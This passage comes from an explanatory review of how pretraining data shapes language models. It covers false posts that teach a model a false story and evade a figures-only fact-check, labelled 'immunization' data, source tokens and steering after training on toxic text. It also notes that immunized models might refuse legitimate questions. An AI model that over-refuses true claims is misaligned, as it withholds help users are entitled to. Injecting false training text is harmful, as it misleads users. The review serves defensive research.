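To test the effects of the number and the wording separately, the researchers wrote passages that gave the number of people as either 24 or 183, and referred either to "arrests for arson" or to the charges police had described. After training on the arrest wording, the model falsely claimed there had been arrests in 58% of answers when the number was 24 and 67% when it was 183. After training on the charges wording, it made no such claims with either number. A fact-checking scorer that compared only the figures would have approved the passages reporting 24 arrests for arson, even though they taught the model the false story.

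With further training, the models gave the number 183 less often, in three of 48 replies at the end compared with 22 of 48 early on. But errors based on that number became more common. Over the same period, wrong answers about whether more than 50 or more than 100 people were charged rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. Errors also rose after neutral training, from 55 to 68, so the false posts were not the only cause.

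The experiment gives little guidance on how many false posts are safe. In one run with 25 false passages, the model mentioned arson arrests in six of 12 answers, compared with five of 12 in the matching run with all 100. With so few answers, the difference between the runs is not meaningful, but their similar results suggest that a filter that removed three quarters of the posts might not have helped much. The model was also small and, as with the capitals, it read the false text shortly before the test.

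### Keeping falsehoods and labelling them

Removing false text has a drawback, because a model that is never trained on false claims gets no practice in rejecting them. In *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) propose "model immunization". After pretraining, the developer fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on a small set of examples, 5% to 10% of which are false claims. Each false claim comes with a label marking it as false and a correction.

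They argue that misinformation has recognisable patterns of language, such as "some experts believe", references to studies that do not exist, and questions that assume something false. Removing individual claims leaves these patterns in the corpus, whereas labelled examples could teach a model to resist new claims that use them.

To test the idea, Raza and colleagues collected 1,611 false claims about politics, health and science from fact-checkers and mixed them with 30,609 ordinary questions and answers. They fine-tuned four models with between 3.8 billion and 8 billion parameters. On average, accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 40.1% to 52.5%, and the models rejected 76.0% of 200 new false claims, up from 45.8%. For one of the models, Mistral 7B, the researchers also varied the share of false claims:

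| Share of false claims | TruthfulQA | New false claims rejected | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 42.3% | 47.5% | 58.4% |
| 2% | 47.8% | 64.5% | 58.2% |
| 5% | 55.8% | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| 10% | 57.2% | 83.5% | 57.1% |
| 20% | 56.8% | 85.0% | 55.2% |

Most of the benefit came from the first 5%, and at 20% the model's general knowledge declined more. The protection was weaker on unfamiliar subjects. A model trained only on false health claims rejected 84% of new health claims, 69% of science claims and 62% of political ones.

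All 200 claims in the rejection test were false, so a model that rejected everything would get a perfect score. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that immunized models might refuse legitimate questions, but they did not measure how often the models rejected true claims. They also did not compare immunization with fine-tuning on the same corrections without the false claims, which could show whether including the false claims helped.

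Extending the method to pretraining would be much harder. Fact-checkers had already judged the 1,611 claims, but a developer would need a scorer to label billions of pages. If the scorer labeled a true page false, the model would learn to reject something true, which is worse than losing the page's information to a filter. Such mistakes could easily outnumber correct "false" labels, since in the earlier example of rare propaganda, only 3.5% of the flagged pages were propaganda.

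### Source names as labels

A developer can label a page with its source without deciding whether the page's content is true. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested a simple version of this in pretraining. They trained models similar to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on invented biographies and estimated how much information about the people each model had stored.

In the main test, an eighth of the training text was "useful" biographies, which described each person 100 times in different words. The rest was junk, biographies drawn from a pool of 100 million people, each of whom appeared too rarely for the models to store much about them. With this junk, the models stored as little as a twentieth of the useful information they could store without it. The reduction shrank to a factor of 3 when the useful text described each person 300 times, and to a factor of 1.3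 at 1,000 times.

Allen-Zhu and Li then put the same special token at the start of every useful biography, as a developer might put "wikipedia.org" at the start of each Wikipedia page. The loss at 100 readings shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The models had learned during training that the text after the token was worth storing, without being told what the token meant.

The result is good evidence that source labels can affect which facts a model stores, but it does not show that they would affect which claims a model treats as true. The junk was random and did not contradict the useful biographies. The useful text was distinguished by repetition, and propaganda is repeated too. If a model learned to favor sources whose claims recur, a propaganda site's name might help it store the site's claims. When the junk covered only 1,000 people, repeated many times, it did not reduce the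 storage of useful facts, so a test of storage alone would not reveal any harm from repeated propaganda.

A more relevant experiment would train a model on two labeled sources that give conflicting accounts of the same people, one accurate and one false, and then ask it questions without naming a source. If the model still gave the false answers, labeling the sources would not be a substitute for filtering.

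### Toxic text that made a model easier to control

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger case for keeping unwanted text, though it covers insults and hate instead of falsehoods. The researchers pretrained models with one billion parameters on C4, a filtered web corpus, and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive content. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0 to 25%, while the amount of C4 stayed at about 20 billion tokens. They trained two models for each share.

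Without further treatment, models trained on more 4chan text generally wrote more toxic text. The advantage appeared when the researchers used steering, which finds a pattern in the model's internal values associated with toxic language and shifts those values away from it as the model writes. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, along with the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text.

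| 4chan text | Steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen prompts | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| None | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| None | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

With weak steering, the model trained partly on 4chan text was less toxic than the clean model and predicted ordinary text almost as well. Strong steering reduced toxicity further but made the predictions clearly worse. Training data with about 10% 4chan text gave the best results. Li and colleagues think that a model needs enough toxic examples to represent toxicity separately from other concepts, so that steering can suppress it without disturbing much else. Consistent with this, simple classifiers detected toxic text slightly more accurately from the internal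 values of the 4chan-trained model than from those of the clean model.

The benefit of including toxic text depended on the later training method. With DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, including 10% 4chan text in the earlier training data reduced toxicity on the ToxiGen prompts from 38.9 to 27.5. With ordinary fine-tuning, toxicity fell only from 39.3 to 37.6.

Li and colleagues also tested pretraining with labels for toxicity, which software can score fairly well from the text. Using two methods from earlier research, they labelled each passage with either its toxicity score or a sentence stating whether it was toxic, then prompted the model for non-toxic text. The labels cut toxicity on the ToxiGen prompts to about 20, roughly half the clean model's score, but reduced it by less than three points on RealToxicityPrompts.

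Falsehood would probably be harder to handle in this way. An insult is usually recognisable from its words, so a model can learn what toxic posts have in common without any labels. The wording of a false date doesn't show that it is false, so a model that had stored the date as a fact might have no internal sign of falsehood for steering to act on. Li and colleagues did not test false text, and they leave to future work the question of whether their result applies to properties other than toxicity.
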